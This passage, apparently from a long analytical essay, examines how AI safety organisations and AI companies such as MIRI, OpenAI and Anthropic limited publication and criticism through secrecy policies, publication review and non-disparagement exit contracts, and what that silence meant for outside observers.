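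MIRI was then pursuing what Soares called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he could not understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity. By twenty he could, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had developed since 1700. He thought researchers were still similarly confused about "optimisation" and about aiming an AI at a chosen task, and that nobody could safely direct a very powerful system until those ideas were clearer.

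Soares used two analogies to ask whether clearer ideas would also speed up dangerous AI. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper bound in place of each number, so the user knows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, Soares wrote, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable anyone to write a program that recognises pictures of cats, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares found it plausible that a successful theory of safe AI would resemble probability theory in this respect.

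He also conceded that the danger would matter less if human-level AI was close, because existing methods would produce it before a new theory could influence them. MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was close. His concession fits poorly with the warnings Taylor recalls from 2017, which paired secrecy with a belief that AI was coming soon. Secrecy could still make sense on a short timeline if open discussion attracts money and talent to the field, but Soares described a different mechanism.

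Soares wrote that it is very hard for researchers to know what ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later. That seems right, but leaders needed the same foresight, because MIRI's policy required someone to decide which results would benefit safety enough to release. The institute also seems to have had some false alarms. In a passage Soares quoted, Salamon, who was on MIRI's board, recalled how "paranoidly" the institute had checked logical induction before publishing it. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. She noted that it contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers were not using it.

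Soares favoured keeping options open because publication cannot be undone. If MIRI waited, it could later choose which findings to develop and whether to give them to the public, to other closed research groups, or only to groups that took security seriously. But he accepted that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone was to have wasted effort finding it independently. Because MIRI believed it was working against a deadline, it also could not assume that a withheld idea would still be useful when released.

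Even if all of this is true, silence is a sensible default only if outsiders would gain little from seeing the work, and Soares argued that this was the case. He compared MIRI's research at the time to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, hundreds of pages of observations that were of little use to most scientists until James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. Of the five reasons in his summary of the policy, only two concerned dangerous insights. The others were that MIRI was in a hurry, that half-confused ideas would help few readers, and that explaining and defending its intuitions would slow the research.

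Soares also reported that the institute had tried closed retreats and rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would be shared outside without a long process and general agreement. Researchers, including Soares, said they thought more freely there. Many had previously avoided whole areas of thought because they hadn't yet worked out whether ideas there could be misused. This is a serious benefit if it is real, since scientists who censor their own thinking may never reach the discovery they want. However, the evidence was the researchers' own impressions, and Soares did not compare what they produced in open and closed settings.

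The new policy was partly meant to make it easier for colleagues to talk to each other. Researchers could share an idea inside MIRI first and consider its dangers before sharing it more widely. Soares's reasons for withholding research from the public therefore do not justify the rule Taylor remembered against asking colleagues about their projects.

### Whether the danger argument covers doubts about the mission

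If a MIRI researcher had concluded in 2018 that the institute's new research would never help anyone control a real AI system, publishing that opinion would not have shown anyone how to build one. MIRI could have answered the opinion if it was wrong, but no reply can make a dangerous design harmless. Soares's argument was about results, and it does not imply that staff should keep quiet about whether the institute's plan is any good.

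Some doubts are harder to separate from the results that prompted them. A researcher might conclude from a secret experiment that the plan is failing, and the same experiment might reveal a way to make AI more capable. She could publish her conclusion without the method, but readers would have to take her word for it. Forecasts raise a similar problem. A developer could learn little from the predicted date of an AI advance, but perhaps a lot from a detailed explanation of which methods will achieve it first.

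A leader might also argue that criticism is dangerous because it weakens an organisation that is reducing the risk of catastrophe. This assumes that the organisation is reducing the risk, which is what a critic of the mission doubts. Unlike instructions for making a pathogen, which are dangerous whoever is right about the organisation's plan, criticism of the plan is dangerous only if it is wrong and readers believe it. The usual remedy for that is a public reply.

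MIRI's policy indirectly affected critics of its mission by withholding the evidence they would need. Soares expected the institute to get fewer insights and less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and prospective donors to find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. He called the policy's drawbacks substantial and thought MIRI would probably bear most of them in full. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge even the work they could see mainly on abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations. Sceptical donors therefore had little to examine, and sceptical employees could not support their case by publishing research they had seen.

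Outsiders cannot tell from an institute's silence whether it is withholding a dangerous, worthless or embarrassing result. Another closed research group could in principle have reviewed MIRI's unpublished results and confirmed that they were real and hazardous. Soares mentioned such groups as possible recipients of particular findings, but not as a check on MIRI's decisions.

Outsiders can ask whether an organisation withholds good news as readily as bad. It would be suspicious if it published its successes and cited danger only when something failed. MIRI said it was excited about its new research and would not be sharing the technical details any time soon, so by its own account it was keeping its most promising work private too. This is only weak evidence against the idea that it was using secrecy to hide failure, because nobody outside could confirm that the work was promising.

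### Reputation, funding and influence

The argument from reputation is that donors, regulators or the public will react badly to a publication, so the organisation will lose money or influence and its safety work will suffer. This could happen even if nobody misuses what they read. A small institute with one main donor has good reason to worry about this, as does a company under investigation if a careless sentence by one of its staff could be used against it.

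The argument from reputation and funding, unlike the argument from danger, applies directly to criticism of the organisation, and it is often strongest when the criticism is correct. A donor may ignore a weak objection to an institute's plan, but a convincing one could lead her to stop giving. If the institute suppresses the objection to keep her money, she continues to fund a plan she would have rejected had she known about it. Withholding a pathogen's design doesn't mislead anyone in this way. Three disputes show how people have cited concerns about reputation, funding or influence, and how much each concern affected what readers eventually saw.

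### Cremer, Kemp and the fear of losing funders

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The field overlaps with AI safety and shares some of its funders. Many people in it belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's existing approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They focused on the approach they considered most influential, which they called techno-utopian, and objected that its proponents had built particular moral values into their analysis of risk. This was mission criticism rather than a report of a colleague's misconduct, though it was aimed at a whole field.

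In her forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how people had responded to drafts of the paper. More than 20 reviewers had read it, and she and Kemp had chosen about half of them for their expected scepticism. The published paper was version 28. Many reviewers, including committed effective altruists, had disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others had accused the two of lacking rigour and having bad intentions.

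According to Cremer, some reviewers told her and Kemp that their criticism was invalid because the community was already intellectually diverse and welcomed criticism. The same people, she wrote, then tried to stop the paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether this fear was justified. They reported losing "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper.

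Several people who controlled funding replied under the post. One wrote that he would not hold the criticisms against the authors or their institutions in any funding decision, and that he disagreed with discouraging such work. Another was glad the paper had come out and saw no risk in it that should have made the authors consider withholding it. This commenter said that whoever had told them funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which also made grants, said it was interested in funding critiques of popular ideas in the movement. A fourth commenter apologised for what the authors had been through and invited proposals for in-depth critical work, promising to consider them by the end of January.

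These replies are good evidence that the funders did not ask anyone to suppress the paper. The funders also made their promises in public, which makes it harder for them to punish the authors later. But the reviewers' fear may still have been real, because a scholar who depends on a handful of donors may keep quiet, and advise others to do so, without any donor having asked. Cremer described other signs of this chilling effect. Some readers thanked the two authors privately and said they would not dare to write such a paper themselves, and some who agreed with it asked not to be named.

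The account's weak point is that it does not explain what the reviewers did. One commenter asked what it meant to have "tried to prevent the paper being published", whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and whether any of the scholars the paper criticised had retaliated. Recommending against publishing a bad paper is an ordinary part of a reviewer's job, but warning the authors that they will lose their grants is not. Cremer clearly believed that some reviewers had given such warnings. The reviewers are anonymous, and their side of these conversations is missing.

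The same commenter thought the paper was poorly argued because it tried to cover too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. The commenter also thought it left out how defenders of the approach respond to criticism. If the reviewers agreed, that would partly explain their hostility. Cremer complained that she and Kemp had faced a much higher burden of proof than authors with more orthodox views, and she wondered how many orthodox ideas would have survived the same scrutiny. She also wrote that the best predictor of a negative review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. That is her impression of about 20 people, and members of a movement may know its arguments better as well as feel more defensive about it.

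Commenters then debated whether funders should ever limit the spread of ideas they consider wrong. The commenter who had criticised the paper argued that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of bad arguments that would do harm if people believed them. The commenter stressed that this was a general point and did not justify cutting anyone's funding over this paper. Another reader objected that the proposal would give funders "a huge and dictatorial responsibility". When someone said that people should argue against harmful ideas and never suppress them, a reader countered with the example of instructions for making untraceable poisons. Someone replied that these were instructions, whereas the proposal had been to limit arguments because people might believe them.

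Cremer seems to have thought that people in the movement had blurred this distinction, because one of the reforms she proposed was to "stop classifying everything as info hazards". She also wanted the movement to fund critical work, protect whistleblowers and depend less on a few large donors.

One participant defended funders' freedom to choose, asking why an animal-rights foundation shouldn't prefer applicants who care about animals. The reply was that sharing a foundation's basic concern is different from sharing its conclusions. Funders judge researchers repeatedly, and a test of whether applicants care about animals can gradually become a test of whether they agree with the funder about how to help animals. AI safety donors could make the same mistake. They may reasonably decline to fund people who don't care about the risks of AI, but a researcher who expects the donors' preferred plan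 to fail may care about those risks just as much.

Reviewers discouraged publication of *Democratising Risk*, but nobody blocked it. They also helped reshape the paper, as reviewers ordinarily do. The long process probably delayed it, though Cremer did not say how much of the delay came from ordinary revision and how much from opposition.

### Altman's objection to the Toner paper

Helen Toner joined the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in 2021. She also worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which in October 2023 published a policy brief she had written with colleagues on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. The summary on CSET's website defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through. For example, a company that publicly commits to testing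 its models risks embarrassment if it then skips the tests.

In one of their three case studies, on companies that release large language models, the co-authors described how Anthropic had held back its model Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. They thought this showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the kind of "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had appeared to encourage. One of OpenAI's directors had thus publicly compared the company unfavourably with a competitor.

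Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Toner about the brief and reprimanded her, according to Futurism, which cited an email of his that The New York Times had seen. He believed the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company over a leak of users' data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

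Altman's point about weight is reasonable, because readers would take the same comparison more seriously from a director than from an unconnected academic, and a regulator might treat it as coming from inside the company. A chief executive can fairly ask directors to raise such criticism with the board before publishing it. But OpenAI's board was there to oversee the company for a nonprofit with a public mission, which included judging whether the company rushed its releases. Outsiders also have less reason to trust a director's praise of the company if she may never criticise it in public. Nothing in the reported email suggests that Altman thought the brief would help anyone misuse AI, so his objection was about the company's reputation and its position with a regulator.

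In a 2024 interview, Toner made the more serious allegation that Altman lied to other directors after the brief came out to try to get her off the board. Hetzner (2024) reported her account in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* and noted that OpenAI had not responded to his request for comment. Toner said the board was already seriously discussing firing Altman by the time of the alleged lies. She accused him of withholding information from the directors for years, and said they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. By her account, the quarrel over the brief added to the board's existing distrust.

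Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave evidence on the same episode in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an anonymous repost of a TechCrunch report, Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley intended to remove Toner. If the repost is accurate, this is important support for Toner, because McCauley knew her own intentions. She was not neutral, however, since she had joined Toner in voting to dismiss Altman.

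Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman and used testimony from Toner and other former OpenAI figures to attack his credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned the company's nonprofit mission and its turn to profit, so the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman lied to the directors about Toner. Her allegation has some support from a second director but remains unproved.

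Altman complained after the brief was published, so he did not block, delay or change it. His reprimand could have discouraged Toner from publishing something similar again. If he then tried to remove her from the board because of the brief, as she alleges, that was attempted retaliation, whether or not any law protected her. Any such attempt did not succeed directly, since Toner left only after she and three other directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he returned after most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave.

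### Publication review at OpenAI: Brundage's reasons

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there. He had been head of policy research and then senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he listed limits on publication among his reasons for leaving. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and people examined its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important.

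He was careful not to accuse anyone. He thought it reasonable for companies to place some limits on publication, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policies. But he had not always agreed with how the company reviewed papers, and the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also wanted more time for research and more independence, and he felt he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. He could not say which of these reasons mattered most.

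Brundage was not a critic of OpenAI's mission. He called advising the company on AGI essentially his dream job and encouraged others to work there, especially on safety. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, but added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He had been able to tell them this, and he said it publicly as he left. By his account, OpenAI also offered to support his independent work.

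His case shows how researchers can come to hold back work without anyone setting out to silence a critic. A paper about job losses or regulation might create a legal problem, embarrass the company in front of a government or contradict something an executive has said. As a company becomes more prominent, more of its managers have a legitimate reason to ask for changes. Each request may be sensible, but together they can make writing about a subject too slow or tiring. A researcher may drop an idea before submitting it, and the company would then have no record of a refusal.

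Brundage's post is evidence that publication review discouraged him and limited what he could cover, but he named no paper that OpenAI had rejected. He also acknowledged that his employment cast doubt on the work he did publish, because it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working in it and people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. Strict review makes this problem worse, because readers who know a company filters its research have reason to discount even its honest results.

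Fortune (2024) described the closure of Brundage's team as another sign of OpenAI's changing attitude to safety, and reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August. Brundage described the closure more neutrally, saying that he was helping to move some of the team's projects to another team and that most of the staff were joining other teams at OpenAI. The economic researchers, who had been part of his team until recently, were moving under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

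### Cunningham and research on jobs

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. Citing unnamed sources and his farewell message to colleagues, Wired reported that December that he had been frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing negative findings, such as data on the jobs that AI might replace. At least one other member of the team had reportedly left as well.

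Gizmodo and eWeek described Cunningham's message differently. Gizmodo reported him as saying that the team was more or less functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". Advocacy had taken over in Gizmodo's version, whereas in eWeek's the researchers were still contending with the pressure to advocate. Both are second-hand summaries of a message he wrote for colleagues, so neither is a safe basis for saying that he accused the company of burying a specific result.

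Wired also reported that Chatterji, the chief economist, answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had worked for President Bill Clinton and was known for managing political damage. The economists had previously belonged to a team whose job was to prepare OpenAI and the world for powerful AI. After the move, they had to make the case for publishing bad news to Lehane, who was responsible for how governments and the public saw OpenAI and had an obvious interest in how a paper predicting job losses would be received. This doesn't prove that he interfered with any study.

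OpenAI's economists have described their work quite differently, though not in reply to Cunningham. In *The “How” and “Why”*, the Economic Research team said it measures layoffs and changes in the labour market, among other things, and wants to show where AI may cause disruption as well as where it creates opportunity. The team said its role was to inform the public without overclaiming. It added that a small team inside an AI company could not be the only source of truth, and that it worked with universities, governments and other institutions.

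OpenAI still publishes research on job losses. In 2026 it released *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study of how AI might affect American employment. Its economists warned against overstating immediate disruption and against understating the long-run impact. They found that 18% of US jobs faced a relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, but that even these were more likely to be reorganised or expanded than lost. Morningstar presented the study as a response to gloomier forecasts.

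However, a reassuring study doesn't disprove the accusation that OpenAI was holding back studies with worse findings. Readers might see the same paper whether the economists honestly found that near-term losses would be limited or managers let through only the findings that suited the company. To tell which happened, readers would need a list of the studies the team began, the drafts it submitted for review, and the changes managers requested. OpenAI's critics would need the same records to support their accusation, since "more guarded" could describe anything from extra checks on a weak analysis to the rejection of a sound one.

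Cunningham co-authored published research on how people use ChatGPT while he was at OpenAI, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the nonprofit he joined afterwards. The reports allege that OpenAI discouraged some unfavourable research and may have held it back, but they do not identify a paper that it blocked, delayed or rewrote.

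## Contracts that bind departing staff to silence

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its managers held back the economists' findings. The exit contracts that OpenAI used until May 2024 are much better documented, because former employees gave them to a reporter, who published them. The contracts contained a confidentiality clause and a non-disparagement clause. A remark by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, shows the difference.

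In June 2024, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first" to build AGI, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The remark contains no test result, release date or technical detail, so a clause protecting secrets would not normally cover it. But OpenAI's contract also forbade "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" intended to harm the company's reputation, according to excerpts in a LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Calling a company reckless is derogatory on any ordinary reading. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the contract, but a former colleague bound by it would have broken it by saying the same thing.

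The non-disparagement clause matters most for critics of the mission, because their criticism usually rests on public information. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research and a former OpenAI employee who had signed the contract, pointed out in a reply to the post that confidentiality already barred criticism based on what she had seen inside. The ban on disparagement therefore added a restriction only on criticism based on public information.

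### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Kelsey Piper first described the contract publicly on 17 May 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later, Vox published her second story, along with the documents.

The pressure to sign began with the papers that employees signed when they joined. According to a thread reproduced in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, many employees earned more from units in the company's future profits than from their salaries. They could sell these units only in tender offers, which were occasional sales that OpenAI organised. Under the joining papers, OpenAI would cancel their units, even vested ones they had already earned, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. None of the employees the thread's writer spoke to had thought much about this requirement. A general release usually just means that the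 two sides give up legal claims against each other.

OpenAI gave departing staff a long contract that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the contract existed. They also agreed not to recruit OpenAI's staff or interfere with its business relationships, and accepted liability for all damages that a breach might cause. In return, they kept the equity they had already earned.

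The joining papers allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one person asked for another week, a representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. A second person asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". These people had a week to find a lawyer and make a decision that might cost them millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

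One former employee declined the first contract and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead warned him that he would be excluded from future tender offers. Units he could never sell would have been worth little to him, but OpenAI could still truthfully say it had not taken them away. The company later told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

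A reader of *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* thought departing employees might have been able to avoid agreeing to silence. The papers they signed on joining seemed to require a general release, but not necessarily OpenAI's version, so a plain waiver drafted by their own lawyer might have been enough. The reader was not a lawyer and had seen only part of the text. Even if the idea was sound, the secrecy clause made it harder for former employees to share such advice.

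OpenAI did not always threaten departing employees' equity to keep them silent. A former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, had signed a non-disparagement agreement but had no equity to lose. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019, the year the company added its commercial arm.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo said he had left OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He was a critic of its mission because his doubt concerned the company's central task.

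He explained his refusal in a LessWrong discussion started by simeon_c, a user who wanted donors to reward it. He found the equity hard to value but estimated that he had given up at least 85% of his family's net worth, which he confirmed meant they had about $15 left for every $85 given up. He said they were doing fine.

He refused only because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later. He still could not reveal secrets, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined. He gave up a great deal to keep his ability to criticise the company, even though he wasn't yet sure what he would say and the prospect of media attention scared him a little.

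Other participants debated whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and donating the money. One replied that he might well go on to lead an AI safety organisation or hold a policy job, and that a person who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably not do either. Another thought donors would do better to fund a lawsuit than to compensate individuals, because a ruling against OpenAI might reassure everyone who had left, while many of them might never hear about a fund.

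Piper reported that Kokotajlo had confirmed that he had to surrender the equity. OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. These statements could both be true if he believed he had forfeited units that the company had not yet formally cancelled. When Piper asked whether the promise was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Sources close to the company told her they understood it to be one.

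### What OpenAI's leaders knew

On 18 May, Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said OpenAI had never used it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had gone unnoticed.

The documents that Vox published four days later raised doubts about both accounts. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated that people with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the contract containing the restrictions. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers repeated the 60-day condition, gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell,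 and allowed it to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. Vox asked how these clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

Gizmodo read the documents as a sign that Altman did know. They make his denial harder to believe, but his signature shows only that he was responsible for the terms. Chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have drafted, and he may not have read these closely. He could also have known that OpenAI had the power to cancel equity without knowing that staff were using it to get departing employees to sign a ban on criticism. Kwon's position is more difficult, because his letter was short and stated the condition openly. OpenAI has admitted that the provision existed, and the emails show that staff used it to pressure departing employees. Whether Altman knew about that pressure remains disputed.

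Altman first invited worried former employees to contact him individually. On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff. According to CNBC, which saw the memo, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested units "regardless of whether" the recipient had signed. That wording covers Kokotajlo. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the person. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

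Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of the agreements, guessed that the exception mainly concerned the group that had left to found Anthropic. Piper thought it also covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. If they were right, some of the people best able to judge OpenAI's leaders still could not criticise them, though some of those people now ran a competitor and would hardly have been neutral.

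The release also left some people unsure what they could say. The former employee from 2017 received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. This person therefore could not safely announce the release until human resources, when asked, gave permission. Barnes said the legal status of her own email was unclear, because the contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

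### What the silence of former staff meant

Suppose 100 people leave a company, and 30 of them have serious criticisms they would publish if free to. If 90 of the 100 sign a lifelong ban on criticising the company and obey it, and the critics are as likely to sign as anyone else, only three critics will speak. Outsiders who don't know about the ban will hear three complaints from 100 people and may conclude that nearly everyone left content. If they knew about it, they would at least know not to treat silence as approval. The secrecy clause therefore misled the public more than an open ban would have.

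The post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* invited former OpenAI employees who were not bound by non-disparagement agreements to say so publicly, which would make the silence of others more conspicuous. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website saying it has never received a secret government demand for its users' data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that a demand has arrived.

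The post included an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and estimated that over 500 might have signed such agreements. By mid-2024, only five had publicly reported being released from theirs. The list included senior staff at the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and at an organisation that studies the risks of AI models. The post argued that the public could hardly trust these people's judgement of OpenAI if they were secretly bound by law not to criticise it.

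But the list did not show that the rest of the 500 were still bound. Its first version included three people in senior policy or research jobs who then said they had never signed. Piper wrote that about half a dozen former employees had told her they were free. She also wrote that, apart from those with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI released them if they asked. One of the compilers still found it strange that so few people in policy and testing jobs had spoken up. Hilton suggested that some were still worried about retaliation or still deciding what to say, while others wanted to avoid a public controversy or had nothing critical to say.

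Hilton also doubted that the contracts much affected what these officials said in their jobs, since people in such posts usually avoid attacking particular companies. Others replied that outsiders could not check this. One commenter said that good evidence of such an effect would be a case where someone in a position of trust said something bland about OpenAI while knowing of a problem that only the non-disparagement clause, and not ordinary confidentiality, kept them from mentioning. Nobody in the discussion offered such a case.

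Barnes's experience suggests that the clause only partly explained the silence. She said fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, and she had assumed that the ban did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. But she and many others in the field had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality, researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the informal power of companies, which could become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. OpenAI could cancel a contract by email, but these pressures would remain, so silence was not good evidence of approval even after the release.

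### Anthropic's severance agreements

Two smaller precedents were the exit promise that Curzi described at Leverage and the non-disclosure agreement that Taylor recalled at MIRI. Both accounts are personal recollections, whereas Anthropic admitted using non-disparagement clauses.

In the summer of 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they were not allowed to mention. He said he was confident of this from private information. He also said that Anthropic had offered at least one person a significant sum to sign, but that he knew of no threat to vested equity.

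Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded for the company in comments gathered as *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

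McCandlish said he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a secret agreement in return for a cash payment. McCandlish then clarified that he was "not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", only that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one. The company would still honour its existing obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

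The main difference from OpenAI was that if Nanda had refused, he would have gone without a payment he had not yet earned, whereas people leaving OpenAI risked losing pay for work they had already done. He said nobody had threatened his earlier compensation, though he had no equity at stake. He had never seriously considered declining the offer, and in hindsight he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. When he asked Anthropic to release him, it lifted both the ban on criticism and the secrecy requirement.

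Anthropic does not seem to have offered these terms to everyone. One employee who left in June 2023 reported not being offered them. Another commenter, who had founded a startup, said that both severance templates its advisers supplied had contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Anthropic's lawyers may have used standard wording without any leader setting out to silence critics. But the company had presented itself as one that its employees could hold to account, so it had more reason than most to read its templates. It announced the change only after Habryka's comment, although it had started removing the clauses weeks earlier. Outsiders trying to interpret a former employee's silence would be misled as much by a secret promise made for severance pay as by one made to keep vested equity.

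### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, Hilton and Nanda. Nanda was still under his secret agreement with Anthropic. All four who still worked at OpenAI remained anonymous, less than two weeks after the company apologised and promised to lift its ban. Leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

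The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more about the risks of their systems than they had to disclose. Until governments supervised these companies effectively, they argued, employees would be among the few people able to hold them accountable. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles.

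The letter's first request was that companies not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested pay. OpenAI had conceded most of this in May, before the letter appeared, but kept an exception for mutual non-disparagement clauses. It had told Vox what it expected to happen with tender offers, but had not made a promise. Anthropic had begun removing its own non-disparagement clauses three days before the letter.

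The second principle called for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI responded that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. In his later comments, McCandlish described an anonymous line for reporting breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Reports made through either channel went to the company, so the channels met only part of the request.

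Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risk publicly, provided they protected trade secrets. This would cover a critic of the mission who thinks racing to build AGI is reckless, but it might not cover one who thinks a company's safety research is useless, unless she can show that relying on it creates a risk. A company could also easily endorse a culture of open criticism without changing how its managers treat critics, and outsiders would struggle to verify whether that treatment had changed.

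The fourth and most demanding principle was that companies should not retaliate against people who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing more than necessary and first use an adequate anonymous process where one existed. Where none existed, they wanted employees to remain free to go to the public. A company could reasonably object that an employee might misjudge which secrets were safe to reveal, and that some information about a dangerous model could help people misuse it. OpenAI's statement in May and McCandlish's comments dealt with bans on criticism, and neither included a promise to protect anyone who broke confidentiality to give a warning.

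## Dismissals over contact with outside researchers

Current employees, like those who sign exit contracts, have confidentiality obligations, and breaking one is an ordinary reason for dismissal. OpenAI dismissed two researchers in 2024 and three more in 2026 over alleged leaks or mishandled information. Four of the five have said publicly that the allegations were a pretext, and that the company was punishing them for raising concerns about safety or security, or for working with outsiders.

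Managers can have a bad motive for punishing a real breach. An employee who has annoyed the leadership may also have sent a document he should have kept to himself, and his managers may punish him more harshly than they would a colleague they liked.

### How to recognise a pretext

OSHA's questions about motive are meant for employers, who have the personnel files. Outsiders have only what the two sides make public. From that, they can check whether a clear rule already existed, whether the employer gave a specific written reason, whether it treated comparable conduct the same way, when the dismissal happened, and whether the employer's explanation changed.

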